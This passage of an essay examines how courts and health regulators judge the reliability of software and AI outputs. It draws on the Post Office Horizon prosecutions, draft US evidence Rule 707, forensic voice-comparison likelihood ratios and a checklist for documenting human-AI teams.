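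Neither set of figures covers what the hospitals found or whether they changed anything as a result. Published local tests suggest that such findings matter. The first version of Epic's sepsis model did far worse at Michigan than its developer had reported, and its performance varied widely even among nine hospitals in one network. A hospital that relied on the developer's figures could not have known how well the model worked on its own patients.

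Local testing also usually covers only the program. A survey that asks whether a hospital has "evaluated a model for accuracy" can't show whether anyone tested the doctors and the program together.

### The Post Office and the presumption about computers

In court, one side wants a computer's output accepted and the other wants it rejected. The rule about who must prove what can decide the result.

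In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most of those branches, started to see shortfalls they couldn't explain. The software was faulty, but the Post Office treated the shortfalls as real. Between 1999 and 2015 more than 900 sub-postmasters faced prosecution. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010, while pregnant, for stealing about £74,000 that had never been missing. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that overturned hundreds of other convictions.

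Horizon was ordinary software, but the prosecutions relied on a rule that also covers AI. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. This presumption replaced section 69 of a 1984 Act, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The section had required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had used the computer improperly and that it was working properly, or that any faults had not affected the output. Parliament repealed it in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government.

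The presumption can lead courts to convict innocent people even if computers are usually right, because prosecutors pursue the branches where the computer shows a shortfall. Suppose that in one year Horizon creates a false shortfall at 50 of 10,000 branches and that 50 other sub-postmasters really steal. The system is right about 99.5% of branches, yet half of the people with a shortfall are innocent. A court that knew only the 99.5% would convict all 100. It would be making the same mistake as someone who reads a clinic's overall accuracy as the chance that a "malignant" verdict is right.

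In theory a sub-postmaster could rebut the presumption, but she needed evidence of a fault, and the Post Office and Fujitsu had the records. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, told the government that sub-postmasters' inability to rebut the presumption shows why the burden of proof should shift to prosecutors and developers. It also wants the shift to cover AI outputs such as face matches, and wants prosecutors to acknowledge that a system's known errors can be evidence of innocence.

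The government has answered that the Post Office cases came from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that no change to the presumption can stop people from misleading a court. That is partly right. Under the old rule, section 69, Fujitsu could still have sent a witness to swear that Horizon worked. But the witness would have had to do so in every case, and the defence could have asked how he knew, which would have made the deception harder. Preventing it would also have required somebody with no stake in the answer to examine the system.

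Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for views in January 2025 in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. One difficulty is deciding which evidence a new rule should cover, since making prosecutors prove the reliability of every phone that stored a text message could delay thousands of trials. In February 2026 a member of the House of Lords proposed restoring section 69. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing by a law reform charity, argued that such requirements would become more important as AI and deepfakes reached the courts. The presumption was still in force in February 2026, when a minister, Lord Stockwood, said that work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

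### Proposed Rule 707

American federal courts already examine AI when an expert uses it. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that calls an expert must show that her testimony will help the court, rests on enough facts, and comes from reliable methods that she applied reliably. The rules leave a gap for witnesses who are not experts. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, in which no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant committed the crime.

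The judges and lawyers who advise on these rules tried to close the gap with a new Rule 707. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains why. They worried about a witness who runs a facial recognition program by pressing a button and has no idea how it works. Courts usually deal with second-hand statements by bringing in the speaker for cross-examination, but nobody can cross-examine a program. The first version of the rule, published for comment in August 2025, therefore applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it.

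Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and the committee's revised draft of May 2026 covers only "artificial intelligence". The narrower rule is easier to apply, but it probably wouldn't cover Horizon, which added up transactions and made no predictions, or help an American defendant in Seema Misra's position.

The revised draft also says more about how to prove reliability. Ordinarily, the side offering the output must bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances the judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. An accompanying note lists what judges should consider:

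- whether the training data represent the population in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances;
- what records it keeps, and whether anyone can reproduce the output;
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether they and the opposing side can get access to it;
- whether the opposing side has received enough information about how and why it works.

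A reliabilist would approve of most of this list. The second item is about which past cases count, and the fourth requires a certifier with no stake in the result. A reliabilist would disagree with the note about opacity. According to the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that its method hasn't been shown to be reliable. But the note lets an expert overcome this problem by describing how engineers trained the system and showing that it makes few errors. This exception could cover most modern face and voice recognition, since nobody can retrace those calculations.

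The committee had a reason to put explanation first that doesn't apply in a clinic. A defendant must be able to challenge the evidence against him, and an error rate is of little use for challenging the result in his own case. If he learns that the program compared a blurred image taken from above with a passport photograph, he can argue that the validation tests used better pictures. He needs that information to find grounds for doubting the output, even though the jury may not need it to believe the output.

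The draft sets no maximum error rate. A judge need only find it more likely than not that the system is reliable, and "reliable" could mean one mistake in 20 or one in 2,000. The note suggests warning jurors that machines make mistakes and telling them not to assume an output is right just because a machine produced it.

None of this is law. The committee decided in May 2026 not to publish the revised draft and to consult technology experts in the autumn. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association opposed the rule as redundant, arguing that the existing rules on experts already deal with sophisticated computer analysis. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed,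 telling the committee that prosecutors are already using AI outputs without experts. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bellin now looks to the hearsay rule, which limits second-hand statements, for a solution, although the committee had thought that rule probably didn't apply to machines.

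So neither country has solved the problem. English courts start by presuming that the computer was right, while American federal judges don't, but they have no clear rule for testing the output when the witness is not an expert.

### Comparing voices

In forensic speaker comparison, a program might compare the voice in a recording of a robber's phone call with a suspect's voice in an interview. *From Understanding to Justifying* (Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues, 2024) applies computational reliabilism to AI-based forensic evidence of this sort. As the title suggests, the researchers want courts to ask whether there are good grounds for accepting an output rather than whether anyone understands the algorithm.

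The program's output is typically a likelihood ratio,

LR = P(E | same speaker) / P(E | different speakers),

where E is the similarity that the program measured between the recordings. A ratio of 200 means that this degree of similarity is 200 times as probable if the suspect made the call as it is if someone else did. It doesn't mean that the odds are 200 to 1 that he made it. If any of 1,000 men could have made the call and there is no other evidence, the odds before the comparison are 1 to 999. Afterwards they are 200 to 999, a probability of about 17%. The program could be perfectly reliable and the suspect would still most likely be innocent.

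We can turn Durán's families of reliability indicators into questions about such a ratio. The technical question is whether the ratios are accurate, which the laboratory can test by running the program on pairs of recordings whose speakers it knows. Suppose half of the same-speaker pairs get a ratio of 200 or more. If the ratios are accurate, no more than 25 in 10,000 different-speaker pairs should score that high. If 100 in 10,000 do, the program overstates the evidence against innocent people at least fourfold. A laboratory with only 200 different-speaker pairs could not check this, because it would expect at most one such score.

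Questions about domain knowledge concern whether the test recordings resemble the ones in the case. A program tested on clear calls in English may be unreliable for a short, noisy call in Polish, or when the caller disguises his voice. In the example from Ferrario and colleagues, Clarice's laboratory has rules about when not to use its program. A court should ask what those rules are and whether they allow the laboratory to use the program on the recording in the case.

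The remaining checks concern people and institutions, such as whether a second examiner reviews the work, whether examiners take regular proficiency tests, and whether the laboratory records which version of the program it used. In the Horizon cases, a log of versions and known faults, open to the defence, would have given sub-postmasters the evidence they needed to challenge the presumption that the computer was working correctly.

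Draft Rule 707 covers the first two families fairly well and the third only in part. It addresses independent evaluation and records but barely addresses the skill of the person who ran the program. Rule 702 covers that skill if the examiner testifies as an expert, which is a good reason for courts to want her testimony.

### The reporting checklist

Ferrario and colleagues end their paper with a checklist of 14 items that the designers of a human-AI team should document before anyone uses it. Without these basics, in their view, a claim that the team's outputs deserve acceptance is underspecified. The table compares the checklist with what institutions ask for. It simplifies the rules, and "partly" covers everything from a firm duty with exceptions to a recommendation. The AI Act column describes duties that the EU has postponed, and Rule 707 is a draft.

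| Item | FDA | EU AI Act | US hospitals | Draft Rule 707 | Could a patient see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and conditions of use | Yes | Yes | Varies | Yes | Yes |
| Protocol for consulting the AI | Partly | Partly | Varies | No | If he asks |
| Users' competence | Partly | Yes | Varies | No | If he asks |
| Errors of human, AI and team | AI, sometimes team | AI | AI (61% in 2023) | AI | Sometimes |
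| Complementarity | No | No | Varies | No | No |
| Cost of working together | No | No | Varies | No | No |
| Whether the gain is worth the cost | No | No | Varies | No | No |
| Handling of uncertain cases | Partly | Partly | Varies | No | If he asks |
| Validity of target, labels and inputs | Yes | Yes | Varies | Yes | Sometimes |
| Updates and drift | Yes | Yes | Varies | Partly | Rarely |
| Monitoring and accountability | Partly | Yes | Varies | No | Recalls |
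| Performance by subgroup | Partly | Partly | Bias (44% in 2023) | Partly | Sometimes |
| Fairness of what the AI predicts | No | Partly | Varies | Partly | Rarely |
| Fairness audits | Rarely | Partly | Varies | No | No |

The FDA, the AI Act and the draft of Rule 707 do not call for the three items on complementarity and its cost. This omission matters less for a patient, who can have good grounds for accepting a verdict even without complementarity, than for a manager, who pays for the dermatologist's extra time.

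The missing protocol for how doctors use the AI matters more. A device's instructions specify who may use it and for what, but seldom whether the doctor should examine the mole before or after seeing the AI's result, or what she should do if she disagrees with it. Two clinics can therefore follow the instructions for the same authorised device and still use it in different ways, one reliable and one not. Only the hospital can write this protocol, and American and European rules don't require it to show the protocol to patients.

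A patient can count on seeing only the first item. He can also look up what the FDA authorised a device for, and sometimes how it performed. If he asks, the dermatologist may be able to tell him about the protocol, the staff's training and how doubtful cases are handled. He usually can't get the clinic's own error rates, even where they exist.

Publishing the completed checklist would help, but the checklist specifies what to document without setting a minimum standard for the results. A clinic has to report the errors of the human, the AI and the team, but it could give three averages that don't show how often a "benign" verdict is wrong. The checklist also sets no minimum number of cases, so a clinic could complete it after following up only ten melanomas.

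The checklist also doesn't name anyone to verify the entries. In 2010 the Post Office could have completed much of it for Horizon by listing a scope of use, a training programme, a helpline for reporting problems and a supplier responsible for updates. The entries would have looked reassuring to a judge, but they would have helped Seema Misra only if somebody independent had compared them with Fujitsu's record of faults.
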